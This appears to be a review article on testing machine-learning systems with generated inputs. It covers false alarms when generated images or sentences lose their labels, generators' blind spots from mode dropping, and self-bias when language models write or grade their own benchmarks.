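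The formula for undetected failures doesn't count false alarms. A generator with nothing in common with the tested system could score well on it and still give testers large numbers of absurd roads and ungrammatical sentences. People who favour learned transformations expect the changed inputs to remain valid and keep their labels, and people who favour matched data expect the match to help. All three cases therefore need to address whether generated inputs keep their meaning.

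The sharper disagreement is about inputs the generator leaves out. These omissions matter a great deal if many of the missing inputs occur in real use, but little if most are nonsense. Resolving the disagreement requires knowing what generators omit in practice and whether the tested system fails on those inputs.

If a common origin matters, a model should also have an advantage on its own tests. It should score better on questions it wrote than on equally hard questions from another model, and its tests should miss a larger share of the faults in its own code than in code written by others. Zouhar and colleagues looked for this kind of advantage in translation and found no discernible one, so it can't be assumed.

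Whether a different generator helps depends on why the generator and the tested model fail together. If they share data or a base model, a generator with a different origin should catch more failures. If some inputs are hard for every model, as Eckhardt and Lee's mathematics would suggest, a new generator may miss the same failures as the old one.

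## Do generated test inputs keep their meaning?

*AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that began with a favourable film review: "The result is a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking." A testing tool replaced "powerful" with "terrible" but kept the label "favourable". The test therefore reports a failure when a classifier correctly calls the new sentence unfavourable, and passes a classifier that still calls it favourable.

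A count of failures therefore means little until someone has checked how many of the inputs kept their right answer. Even a small share of changed answers can do a lot of damage. Take a task with two possible answers. Let q be the share of generated inputs whose right answer has changed, and let r be the tested system's accuracy on all of them. The test reports a failure when the system correctly gives the new answer to a changed input, or wrongly answers an unchanged one, so

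share of false alarms among reported failures = q·r / (q·r + (1 − q)(1 − r)).

Suppose 2% of the generated inputs have changed meaning. If the system is 90% accurate, about 16% of the reported failures are false alarms. If it is 99% accurate, the share rises to 67% because the system makes fewer real errors. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, mention a similar effect from their earlier work: images misclassified by a good classifier were more likely to be invalid than images misclassified by a poor one.

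Many image generators make this worse by searching for failures. They alter a picture of a 5 until the classifier no longer labels it "5". This can happen because the classifier has made an error or because the picture now shows a 6.

### Fives that stopped being fives

Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators on three image classifiers, two for digits and one for photographs, and kept only images that changed the classifier's answer. Every test started from an image of a 5 or, for the photograph classifier, a pizza. Each generator made 100 images for each digit classifier and 20 for the photograph classifier. The researchers then recruited 220 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing service to say what the images showed, or that they showed nothing relevant. Two people judged each image, and the researchers excluded images when the two disagreed about validity.

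In this table, "valid" is the percentage of images that people recognised as belonging to the task, and "kept" is the percentage of those valid images that still had their original label.

| Tool | Digits: valid | Digits: kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: kept | Photographs: valid | Photographs: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 | 92 | 77 | 79 | 90 | 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 | 99 | 96 | 50 | 100 | 95 |
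| SINVAD | 100 | 58 | 90 | 9 | 60 | 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 | 54 | 81 | 46 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 | 93 | 61 | 9 | – | – |

Only SINVAD and Feature Perturbations use learned generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, and DeepJanus redraws digits as adjustable outlines. SINVAD's house numbers looked fine to people, but 91% of the valid ones had become a different number. On handwritten digits, both learned generators changed the label in over 40% of valid images, while DLFuzz's faint noise almost never changed it.

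The house-number results probably overstate the problem. These small, blurry pictures sometimes include part of a neighbouring digit, and the study doesn't compare the results with how people read the unaltered pictures, so some of DLFuzz's 50% may be ordinary misreadings. The photograph results are based on very little data. People agreed about only ten of SINVAD's images, and accepted six.

### One search, three kinds of generator

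Those tools differ in how they search as well as in how they make images. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, removed that difference by giving a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model the same search. It repeatedly alters the numbers from which the generator makes an image, and keeps the versions with the lowest

score = confidence in the original class − highest confidence in any other class.

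A negative score means the classifier's predicted class has changed, and the search stops. The score does not measure whether the picture still shows the original object.

The team tried five tasks, with 100 starting points for each generator, and recruited 364 people to judge the results. Two people judged each image, which counted as valid only if both recognised it. The table shows how many reported failures were valid and kept their label when the search took larger steps.

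| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Across all the tasks, 363 of the 1,104 reported failures, about a third, passed both checks. This count is stricter than Riccio and Tonella's because images on which the two judges disagreed stay in the total. The raw number of failures can also be badly misleading about which generator is best. On house numbers, the diffusion model had the most reported failures but the fewest that passed both checks.

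The diffusion model did much better on photographs. The team had adapted a version of Stable Diffusion to each task and gave it a text prompt naming the object to draw. Maryam and colleagues suggest that it struggled with handwritten digits because it had originally learned from colour images. The VAEs and GANs learned from the same training data as the classifiers but still changed labels. The generators also differed in size, design and the instructions they received, so the comparison can't show how much the training data mattered.

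The team compared two step sizes, one ten times the other, and found that the larger step did not consistently produce more invalid images or more images that no longer matched their labels. They credit this partly to the prompts and class labels and partly to a rule that kept every number within the range seen during training.

### One bad image in 300, or one in six

A generator that does not search for failures should change an input's correct label less often. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) alters photographs without using the tested system. One model writes a caption, and the language model Llama 2 picks and rewrites details that should not affect the task. A diffusion model then redraws the picture from the new caption, following the edges of the original. For example, a yellow bird on a twig might become a blue bird.

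Five crowd workers judged each image, and at least four had to agree. In a random sample of 300 altered photographs, only one no longer matched its label. In a separate sample of 100 that the classifier ResNet18 had misclassified, people considered 82.7% valid.

These two results are hard to reconcile. ResNet18 misclassified 53% of all the altered photographs. If 17.3% of those were bad, then at least 9% of the whole set was bad, and a random sample of 300 should have contained about 27 bad images, but it contained one. Chance can't plausibly explain this gap. The workers may have answered different questions about the two samples, or applied a stricter standard to one of them. The 82.7% figure is better for counting failures, because it comes from the misclassified images, which are the ones counted. Baresi and colleagues use it to reduce their average failure rate for three classifiers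 from 47.0% to 38.9%, although they checked images from only one of the three.

In the bird example, the edit could also change the correct label. The photographs come from ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include separate bird species, such as the goldfinch and the indigo bunting. A yellow goldfinch repainted blue is still a bird but may no longer be a goldfinch, and a crowd worker could easily miss this.

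DILLEMA also altered driving scenes for a network that labels every pixel with a category such as road, vehicle or pedestrian. People confirmed that roads were still visible in 98.9% of the scenes and vehicles in all 24 scenes they agreed about, but pedestrians in only 11 of 13. The network's errors on pedestrians rose sharply in the altered scenes. Some of its answers may have been counted as errors only because the diffusion model had erased the pedestrians, though 13 scenes are too few to estimate how many.

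Sometimes only an expert can tell whether an altered image's label is still correct. SmartInside AI, which looks for defects in power-line equipment, wanted to test its system in Canadian weather conditions. It added rain, fog and snow to 847 photographs from South Korea using InstructPix2Pix, which had also made the least realistic of the simulated driving scenery. For *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025), two trained labellers rejected images with missing equipment, heavy distortion or invented objects. The company's experts then checked whether each defect, such as a cracked insulator, was still there and whether any new ones had appeared. Only 54.2% of the images were valid, even though they had not been selected by a search for images that cause failures.

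### False alarms in text

Huang and colleagues ran the equivalent check for text. They used four tools to make 8,000 tests for language models built on BERT. The models had to judge sentiment, decide whether one sentence followed from another, or decide whether two questions meant the same thing. The tools reported 3,262 errors. For 500 of these, the team had three people answer each test and rate how natural it sounded and how well it kept its meaning.

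Of the tests, 44% were false alarms, because people's answer differed from the label the tool had kept. By the ratings, 71% had changed in meaning, 57% were unnatural, and only 15% had neither problem. More tests changed meaning than changed label because the label depends on the task. For example, changing "at home" to "at cinema" in a sentence about watching a film leaves the sentiment the same, but the change matters if the task is to decide whether the person went out.

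The 44% covers all four tools, and only one of them, BAE, used a masked language model (BERT) to fill in words. "Terrible" came from a tool that draws its replacements from a knowledge base. BERT also made some strange choices, such as when BAE changed "100% charged" to "100% indicted" in a question about leaving an iPhone plugged in.

AEON, the team's proposed filter, gives each test two scores. The first compares the meaning of the old and new sentences. A language model turns each word into a vector that depends on its context, and AEON compares the vectors in a five-word window around each change, as well as across the whole sentence:

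similarity = 0.1 × lowest window similarity + 0.2 × average window similarity + 0.7 × sentence similarity.

The windows matter because a single changed word has little effect on a whole-sentence comparison. Comparing only the changed word doesn't work either, because opposites appear in similar contexts and so get similar vectors. BERT's vectors for "accept" and "reject", for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.846.

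The second score measures how natural the new sentence is. AEON hides each word in turn and records the probability that BERT assigns to it:

naturalness = 0.6 × lowest probability + 0.4 × average probability.

The review with "terrible" scored 0.58 for similarity, well below the 0.87 that AEON requires for sentiment tests, so AEON rejects it. Its naturalness score of 0.22 just passed the threshold of 0.21, which is reasonable because the sentence is good English with the wrong label.

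Filtering with both scores reduced false alarms from 44% to 26.2%. Huang and colleagues seem to have chosen the thresholds using the same tests, so the filter may work less well on new ones. Because its naturalness score comes from the same kind of model as the tested systems, the filter may also discard sentences with unusual but correct wording, such as "sick" used as praise. The study did not measure how often this happens.

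### Validators that reject what people recognise

People who test image models often check generated inputs with a validator trained on the tested system's own data. Riccio and Tonella compared the verdicts of their human judges with those of two such validators, the filter by Dola and colleagues and SelfOracle, which was first developed for driving systems. Both validators use a variational autoencoder (VAE) and reject images that it reconstructs poorly.

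On average, the validators agreed with people 78% of the time. A validator that accepted every image would have agreed with them more often, about 88% of the time by the same averaging, because people accepted most of the images.

Most of the rejections were mistakes. SelfOracle rejected 136 of the images on which the human judges agreed, and people had recognised 107 of them. Dola and colleagues' filter rejected 256, of which people had recognised 216. The original handwritten digits all have a pure black background, so the validators often rejected a digit with a little noise or light behind it. They also rejected all but one of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, although people could read most of them.

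With varied photographs, by contrast, the validators rejected nothing. A VAE that has learned the edges and textures of ImageNet can reconstruct almost any picture from them, including what Riccio and Tonella describe as an incoherent patchwork.

Neither validator checks whether an image still matches its label. Both accepted all of SINVAD's house-number images, although most now showed a different number. A VAE is a particularly weak check on a generator trained on the same data, because the VAE accepts images typical of that data and the generator is built to produce them.

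The validators also rejected inputs that revealed real failures. SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people had recognised. All 60 had changed the classifier's answer, and 92% of the 75 had kept their label, so at least 50 of the rejected images showed genuine errors. It is less clear whether those errors matter, since Riccio and Tonella doubt that such pixel-level damage often occurs in real use. But DeepRoad's validator rejected every frame of real rain, so validators that compare inputs with the training data probably discard other unfamiliar inputs that users will encounter. To measure how many real errors are missed this way, someone would have to run the tested system on real but unusual inputs and count the errors among those the validator rejects.

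Other automatic checks can also pass images that people reject. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) screened GAN images using the classifier's confidence and the images' similarity to the originals. Human reviewers accepted 88–100% of the clothing images that passed, but only 44–80% of the digits and 52–68% of the small photographs, with about 25 images for each setting. Pulling the GAN towards its average image raised the acceptance rate for digits from 44% to 80%, but reduced a measure of their variety by about a fifth.

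Ghobari and colleagues got better results by combining 13 measures of how an image had changed and sending uncertain cases to a person. The method averaged 97% accuracy across their power-line images and a public set of small photographs. With the same amount of human labelling, it beat both a VAE threshold and a single measure of visual quality. But people still had to label a lot of the power-line images, about a fifth of them to reach 96% accuracy and 43% of them to reach 99%.

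### Using a language model as the validator

Newer tools can use a model to check directly whether the right answer has changed. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) tests vision-language models by altering a picture, its accompanying text, or both. Filters first remove changes that look likely to affect the answer. If the tested model's answer is then not among the accepted ones, a judge model, Llama 4 Maverick, decides whether the original answer still holds, without seeing the tested model's answer. Only afterwards does it decide whether that answer is wrong.

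Even after filtering, the judge confirmed only 81.7% of 148,314 apparent failures. In another 14.8%, the right answer had changed; in 2.1%, the input was invalid or the judge abstained; and in 1.4%, the model had given an acceptable answer that was missing from the list. Nine graduate students checked samples of the confirmed failures and agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of them, depending on the group.

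Changing pictures was safer than changing text. In a task about whether a statement fits a pair of images, the judge confirmed only about 77% of the apparent failures caused by rewording, because the answer often depended on a number or a word like "all". Changing both picture and text was riskiest, since two edits that are harmless separately can change the answer together.

Duan and colleagues chose a judge from a different model family than any of the tested models, and an image filter that didn't share their vision components. This is a sensible precaution, but agreement on confirmed failures can't show whether it worked, because the judge rejects a real failure when it misreads a picture in the same way as the tested model. The students also checked 200 rejected cases, which could reveal some of these mistakes, but both the picture and the text had changed in all of those cases.

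A judge's accuracy also depends on the question. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, a vision-language model agreed with people on 95.3% of 365 questions about generated pictures. On 117 questions that required grounding the answer in evidence, it agreed on only 68.4% when asked directly. Adding a grounding step raised agreement to 91.5%. The question of whether an insulator is still cracked is probably closer to the harder kind.

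### Where the label usually survives

Generated test inputs keep their labels most reliably when a large diffusion model alters a photograph of a single, distinctive object and is given instructions about what to preserve. The pizza tests and DILLEMA's photographs fit this description, and more than 80% of their reported failures proved valid. Clear images also keep their labels when very faint noise is added, though that doesn't require a learned generator. Labels often become wrong when a search alters digits or house numbers through a VAE or GAN, and when a diffusion model redraws equipment whose label depends on a small crack. For text, it is unsafe to assume the label is unchanged wherever one word can decide the answer, as in sentiment or counting, unless each change is checked.

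These judgements come almost entirely from tests that reported a failure. DILLEMA's random sample is the main exception among the failure-finding studies, and it conflicts with DILLEMA's other result. There is therefore still little data on how often a changed label lets a wrong answer pass. To measure this, testers would also need to check a sample of the passing tests by hand.

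## What does a generator leave out?

People can check whether a generated picture still shows the digit 5, but they can't check pictures that the generator never made. A generator can therefore pass every check on validity and labels and still leave out the inputs on which the tested system fails.

A generator can leave out cases because its training data lacked them, like the windscreen wipers that DeepRoad's developers cut from their rain footage. It can also fail to produce cases that were in the data. Researchers call this mode dropping, where a mode is a distinct kind of example, such as one of the ten digits. Searching the training data can reveal the missing wipers but not mode dropping, which happens during training.

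### Why a GAN can skip a kind of picture

A GAN's generator learns only from how the discriminator scores its pictures. Let D(x) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that picture x is real, and G(z) the picture that the generator makes from a list of random numbers z. In the original method, training adjusts the discriminator to raise the following sum and the generator to lower it:

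average of log D(x) over real pictures + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated pictures.

The generator affects only the second average. If it never draws people, nothing in that average refers to the missing people.

The generator is penalized slightly and indirectly for the omission. Suppose one photograph in ten shows people, and the generator produces only the other nine tenths, in the right proportions. A perfect discriminator gives a picture a score of p/(p + q), where p is how common such pictures are in the data and q is how common they are in the generator's output. Every picture from a faultless generator would score 0.5. Pictures from this one score 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or about 0.47, while a picture of something that never occurs in the data scores 0. The penalty for leaving out a tenth of the data is therefore tiny compared with the penalty for producing nonsense.

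Li and Malik (2018), in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*, cite a proof that a discriminator of realistic size can't in general detect mode dropping. They also discuss a popular explanation of mode dropping based on the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)), a measure of mismatch that weights each kind of picture by how often the generator makes it (q), so kinds it never makes add nothing. A common variant of GAN training roughly minimises this quantity, but only if training has access to the true distribution of pictures (p). With a finite training set, the quantity is undefined for a generator that makes new pictures, so the explanation is useful as intuition but doesn't prove much about real GANs.

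Maximum-likelihood training, by contrast, maximises the product of the probabilities the model gives to the training examples, so a probability near zero for a single photograph sharply lowers the whole product. Li and Malik argue that this effectively rules out mode dropping. VAEs and diffusion models train on approximations to this objective and get some of the same protection, though a rare kind of picture still contributes only a few examples to the total. Training also penalises masked language models whenever they give the true word a low probability. But testers can undo this protection after training, as SIT does by keeping only BERT's most likely words.

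### Churches without people

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, identified what several GANs of that period left out. They ran a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with one of 336 kinds of object, on 10,000 real scenes and 10,000 generated ones. They then compared how much of the picture area each kind of object filled in the two sets.

A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. The same design trained on bedrooms left out people, cushions, carpets, lamps and several types of furniture. StyleGAN, a newer design, matched the real bedrooms much better but still made too few doors, wardrobes and people.

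The pixel counts don't show whether the GAN left people out or drew them so badly that the segmentation network missed them. To find out, the team took real photographs of people at churches and searched for the closest picture the GAN could make to each one. Searching the whole network worked poorly, so they searched only its later layers. Those layers can make every picture the whole network can, so if they can't reproduce a photograph, the whole network can't either. The search recovered the GAN's own pictures almost perfectly, so a failure to reproduce a photograph is unlikely to be due to the search.

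The reconstructions left out large human figures but kept the rest of the scene. Someone checking the pictures one at a time would see no smudge to suggest that anything was missing.

The GAN trained on church photographs left out people but kept fountains, even though people were more common in the photographs, so frequency alone did not determine what it left out. Bau and colleagues suggest that GANs omit things that are too hard to draw, but they leave the cause open. Mode dropping creates a shared blind spot only if the model being tested also fails on the omitted objects, and the team did not test any other system for this. A classifier trained on the same photographs would have seen plenty of people and might recognise them well, in which case the omission would hide no failure.

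### Scores that miss heavy losses

Standard measures of variety check whether each real picture has a generated one nearby. One of them, coverage, uses a pretrained network to turn pictures into lists of numbers, so that similar pictures lie close together. It draws a sphere around each real picture that extends to its k-th nearest real neighbour, then reports the share of spheres that contain at least one generated picture. Because one generated picture can lie in many spheres, a few of them can make a large region look covered.

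Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, showed how badly such scores can fail. They generated 1,000 images of each handwritten digit, then replaced a growing share of the 1s to 9s with extra 0s. Standard recall, which is closely related to coverage, didn't change until the other nine digits were gone. When nine tenths of the 1s to 9s had been replaced, the set would have contained about 9,100 zeros and only 100 of each other digit.

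*CADMA* (2026) fixes this by letting each generated picture count only once. It pairs real pictures with generated ones inside their spheres, uses each picture in at most one pair, and finds the largest possible number of pairs. With N real and N generated pictures,

balanced coverage = pairs / N,

shortfall = ordinary coverage − balanced coverage.

The demonstration uses seven clusters of points. The generated points start evenly spread over all seven, then move step by step out of six clusters and into the seventh. True coverage falls in a straight line from 1 to 1/7. Suppose each cluster has 1,000 real points, and nine tenths of the generated points in the six shrinking clusters have moved to the seventh. Each of the six has 100 generated points left, enough for 600 pairs in all, and the seventh has another 1,000 pairs. Balanced coverage is then 1,600 out of 7,000, or 23%. Ordinary coverage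 can stay far higher, because the remaining points may still lie inside most of the spheres. Over the whole test, balanced coverage differed from true coverage by 0.019 on average, and ordinary coverage by 0.204.

*CADMA* calls the shortfall "mode dropping", but the shortfall counts only real pictures that have a generated neighbour and no partner of their own. It therefore drops once the six clusters are empty, even though the loss is then total. A tester has to read it together with the coverage score.

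The next table shows the method's results for five image generators released between 2019 and 2023. Each generator made 25 pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

| Generator | Balanced coverage | Shortfall | No generated neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN (GAN) | 46.1% | 18.0% | 35.9% |
| StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 57.1% | 22.0% | 20.9% |
| GigaGAN (GAN) | 54.9% | 24.4% | 20.7% |
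| ADM (diffusion) | 49.2% | 30.8% | 20.0% |
| DiT (diffusion), standard guidance | 78.6% | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| DiT (diffusion), strong guidance | 82.6% | 3.5% | 13.9% |

Each of these generators was given the class it had to draw, so none could skip a whole class, but they lost variety within classes. For example, when the team ran StyleGAN-XL on smaller photographs, it made too many red cars and no old-fashioned aircraft or roosters like those in the real photographs.

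Guidance is a setting that makes each picture fit its label more closely. Strong guidance improved DiT's balanced coverage but also slightly increased the share of real pictures with no generated neighbour. These percentages depend on the network that measures similarity and on the size of the spheres, so they are better for comparing generators than for estimating how much of reality a generator leaves out.

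### Rare things in diffusion models

Diffusion models generally did better than GANs in these comparisons, but *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) concludes from earlier research that both tend to under-represent rare cases in the sparse parts of their data.

A tester can ask a text-guided model for something rare, but the model may not draw it. Jiang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, found that models often fail on objects with unusual attributes, because training ties each object to its common attributes. Song and colleagues cite a study in which diffusion models sometimes ignored even a specified colour of clothing. If a tester asks for an overturned lorry and gets an upright one, the test log will wrongly list an overturned lorry among the inputs tested.

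Searching for outputs to which the generator assigns low probability may not help much. *Beyond Generative Priors* (Park and Um, 2026) points out that such outputs are rare only relative to the training data. Its example is a dog on a white background, which can be rare in the training data but is not unusual in the world, unlike a stealth aircraft. CIT4DNN's search for rare VAE codes has the same limitation.

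### Do the omissions match the failures?

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) provides the closest evidence. It introduces "Let It Wag!", a set of concepts that are scarce in large web collections. The paper tests 40 versions of CLIP, a type of model that matches pictures with captions, on these concepts, and also tests how well image generators draw them. Both kinds of model did worse than usual, as would be expected if scarce data produced shared blind spots. But these results don't establish that the two kinds of model fail on the same concepts within the set.

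*Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which one diffusion model both generates and classifies images. It recognises soap dispensers reliably but often fails on lotion, ducks and sinks, which its training covered less well. Diffusion models are also worse at generating such concepts. Ordinarily, the model being tested is separate from the generator, so the overlap in their blind spots could be much smaller.

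*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) found only a weak correlation between how often a class appeared in CLIP's training data and how accurately CLIP recognised it. CLIP was accurate even on some rare classes, mostly specialised biological ones such as particular spiders and fungi. Together with the church GAN that dropped common objects, this suggests that rarity is a poor guide both to what a generator omits and to what a tested system gets wrong. The generator's omissions and the system's errors may still overlap, but counting training examples won't establish that they do.

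### Real night and generated night

Several teams have compared results on generated conditions with results on real recordings. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) tested 40 segmentation networks trained only on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. They trained an add-on for Stable Diffusion on the same collection to make it follow a given layout of roads, vehicles and people. They then used prompts to generate scenes at night, in rain, snow or fog, or in India, and checked whether the networks that did well on the generated scenes also did well on real ones.

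*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with hand-written filters. The table gives the correlation between scores on artificial and real images, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Real condition | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL | Hand-written filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
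| Rain | 0.86 | 0.90 | – |
| Snow | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Fog | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| India | 0.71 | 0.93 | – |

The learned generator looks much better for night and fog, and no better for snow, but the two teams tested different networks, which greatly affects the comparison. When Loiseau and colleagues tried the hand-written fog on their 40 networks, it reached 0.70. Plain Cityscapes images, with no fog, reached 0.78, slightly better than Stable Diffusion 1.5. But for night, the generated images predicted the real scores more than twice as well as plain Cityscapes did.

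These results are good for ranking networks, but they can't rule out a shared blind spot. Suppose all 40 networks miss pedestrians with umbrellas, and the generator never draws umbrellas. Every network's score on generated rain would then be too high by a similar amount, and the correlation would hardly change.

The correlations for individual kinds of object are less reassuring. They were −0.16 for bicycles in India and 0.32 for buses at night, and Loiseau and colleagues note that both are uncommon in those conditions. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the correlations were only 0.07 for sky in the rain and 0.00 for vegetation in India, and neither is likely to be scarce.

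Generated weather can change which conditions are hardest for a model. In *t-RAIN* (2023), pedestrian detectors did best in snow on real photographs but worst in snow on generated ones. The scenes differed between the two collections, and the generated people looked odd, so the snow itself may not be the cause. Training on GAN-made images has also given mixed results. In *Vision in adverse weather* (2022), training on generated night images improved detection on real ones by an average of 32 percentage points, but training on generated water droplets made two of the five detectors slightly worse on real droplets.

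All these comparisons use averages over many images. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each real frame with its generated counterpart. The study used 96 pairs, ten diffusion-based generators and three driving networks. With the baseline generator, the areas that one network marked as drivable in the real and generated frames overlapped by an average of 38% of their combined area. Part of this gap must come from training the generators to imitate a computer-rendered copy of the footage. The comparison also doesn't measure whether the network was right about either frame.

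Agreement between the answers was also weak evidence. The team estimated which pixels each answer depended on by looking for a small change to the picture that would change the answer. Across 60 more pairs, how closely the answers agreed had almost no correlation with how closely those pixels agreed. A network might steer the same way in both frames because of the lane markings in one and something in the sky in the other. Passing a test on the generated frame would then be little evidence of how it would drive on a real road.

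### An experiment on omitted failures

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) maps 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. It distinguishes false alarms from false confidence, in which a simulation misses failures that happen in reality. A blind spot shared by the generator and the tested model produces false confidence.

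Re-creating generated scenes in the real world mainly helps identify false alarms. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) rebuilt 53 computer-rendered scenes inside a real car, using three volunteers and a baby doll. The tested system's results on the real and rendered versions agreed 89% of the time. But this method starts from scenes the generator produced, so it can't find the ones it left out.

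None of these studies counts how often the omitted cases are also the failing ones, and there seems to be no published study that does. Such an experiment could begin as Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio does, with labelled inputs from real use:

1. Choose recordings that neither model has learned from, and mark the ones on which the tested system fails.
2. Generate the tests without using those recordings. Then have people decide, for each recording, whether the tests include one of the same kind.
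3. Compare the system's failure rate on recordings that have a matching test with its rate on those that don't.
4. Where there is a match, check whether the system also fails on the generated version. A real failure that becomes a pass is another source of false confidence.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 recordings have no matching test, and the system fails on 20% of those but only 5% of the others. It would fail on 200 recordings without a matching test and 450 with one, so the 10% of recordings without a match would account for 31% of the failures.

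Shared training data might not be the cause of the overlap, since some inputs are hard for every model. Researchers could train a generator and a system on each of two different training sets, then test all four pairings. If shared data matter, the recordings without a match should account for more of the failures when the generator and system were trained on the same set. If difficulty alone explains the overlap, the pairing shouldn't matter.

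## Do models score better on tests they wrote themselves?

Self-bias is a model's tendency to score better on tests it wrote than on tests written by others. Any leniency that comes from a shared origin should be strongest in this case, because the same model writes and takes the tests.

Most of the research is on language models that write whole test questions, a bigger job than altering an existing input. Developers often have a model write a new test because models already score very well on the old ones. The model may also supply the answers or mark the results, and these extra jobs matter a great deal.

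### Three translators, three tests

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, first posted in September 2025) studied three leading models of the time: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts per language direction, following prompts that varied the topic, length and style. All three models then translated all the texts. The main experiments covered translation into English from Bemba, Luo, Kurdish and Aymara, which have far less written text to learn from than English.

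The team ranked the three translations of each text, with 1 as the best, and averaged the ranks over all the texts. Then

self-bias = model's average rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests.

A negative value means the model placed higher on its own test. Xu and colleagues used ranks because different judges score on different scales.

In the full version of the experiment, the model that wrote the texts also scored the translations from 1 to 6. These are the average ranks over the four languages:

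| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Ties must have been common, since without them the three ranks in each column would add up to 6. Every model came first on its own test, so a buyer looking for the best translator would choose a different one depending on the test. Claude came last on both other tests, so its self-bias is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550.

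This measure treats the other models' tests as unbiased, but they have biases of their own. Suppose three translators are equally good and Claude's test is fair, so each has an average rank of 2 on it. If Gemini and GPT each rank first on their own tests, the other two models average 2.5 on each of those tests. Claude's self-bias is then 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, even though its test is fair. The measure can therefore exaggerate a model's bias or attribute bias to the wrong model, but it would not show a bias in all three models if none of the tests were biased.

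### Writing the texts and judging the translations

A model could rank high on its own test because it wrote the texts or because it scored the translations. To separate these effects, Xu and colleagues rescored the translations with MetricX, one of the two automatic judges that Zouhar and colleagues used. They also had each model judge translations of human-written texts from FLORES-200, a multilingual collection.

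| The model's job | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Writing the texts and judging | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Judging only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

The first row matters most for test generation, and the effect there is weak. All three values are negative, but GPT's is only about a quarter of a place in a ranking of three, and the others are closer to zero. Of the first two rows, only the second has marks of statistical significance, which mean that its bias was larger than the first row's. They don't show whether either row differs from zero.

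MetricX and Gemini both come from Google, so MetricX isn't fully independent of Gemini. Their shared origin doesn't seem to have helped Gemini much, since GPT had the largest bias in that row.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two sources of bias compound, and Claude's results fit that conclusion. The team warns against comparing the third row directly with the others because the texts were different, but Gemini and GPT still showed more bias when they only judged than when they did both jobs.

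A model can also be a harsh or lenient judge of everyone, which is a separate matter from favouring itself. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had eleven models grade one another's conversations, then removed each model's average ability and each judge's average leniency:

favouritism = score − assistant's average − judge's average + overall average.

On average, models gained 2.6 points out of 100 from grading their own work, and the smallest gain was 0.5. The judges' average scores for the same work ranged from 40 to 72, so the choice of judge affected scores far more than self-grading did.

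### The same word, dozens of times

To explain why a model translates its own texts better, Xu and colleagues propose that a model with a poor command of a language relies on a narrow set of phrases. This habit makes its texts resemble one another and helps it translate them.

The resemblance was measured with chrF, which scores how many short runs of characters two texts share. Each text's score against a model is the average of its five closest matches among that model's other texts. In Bemba, GPT's texts scored 37.8 against each other, but about 32 against Gemini's and Claude's. Gemini's and Claude's texts were also closest to others from the same model, by roughly two to three points, even though the prompts asked for different topics.

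Xu and colleagues called a text degenerate if it contained at least ten repeated four-word sequences. This was true of 22.3% of Gemini's Aymara and Bemba texts, 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts began with a sensible remark about mobile phones, then repeated the word "lurawinak" dozens of times. Gemini's translation omitted the repetition and ended the sentence normally, with a phrase about "various other activities".

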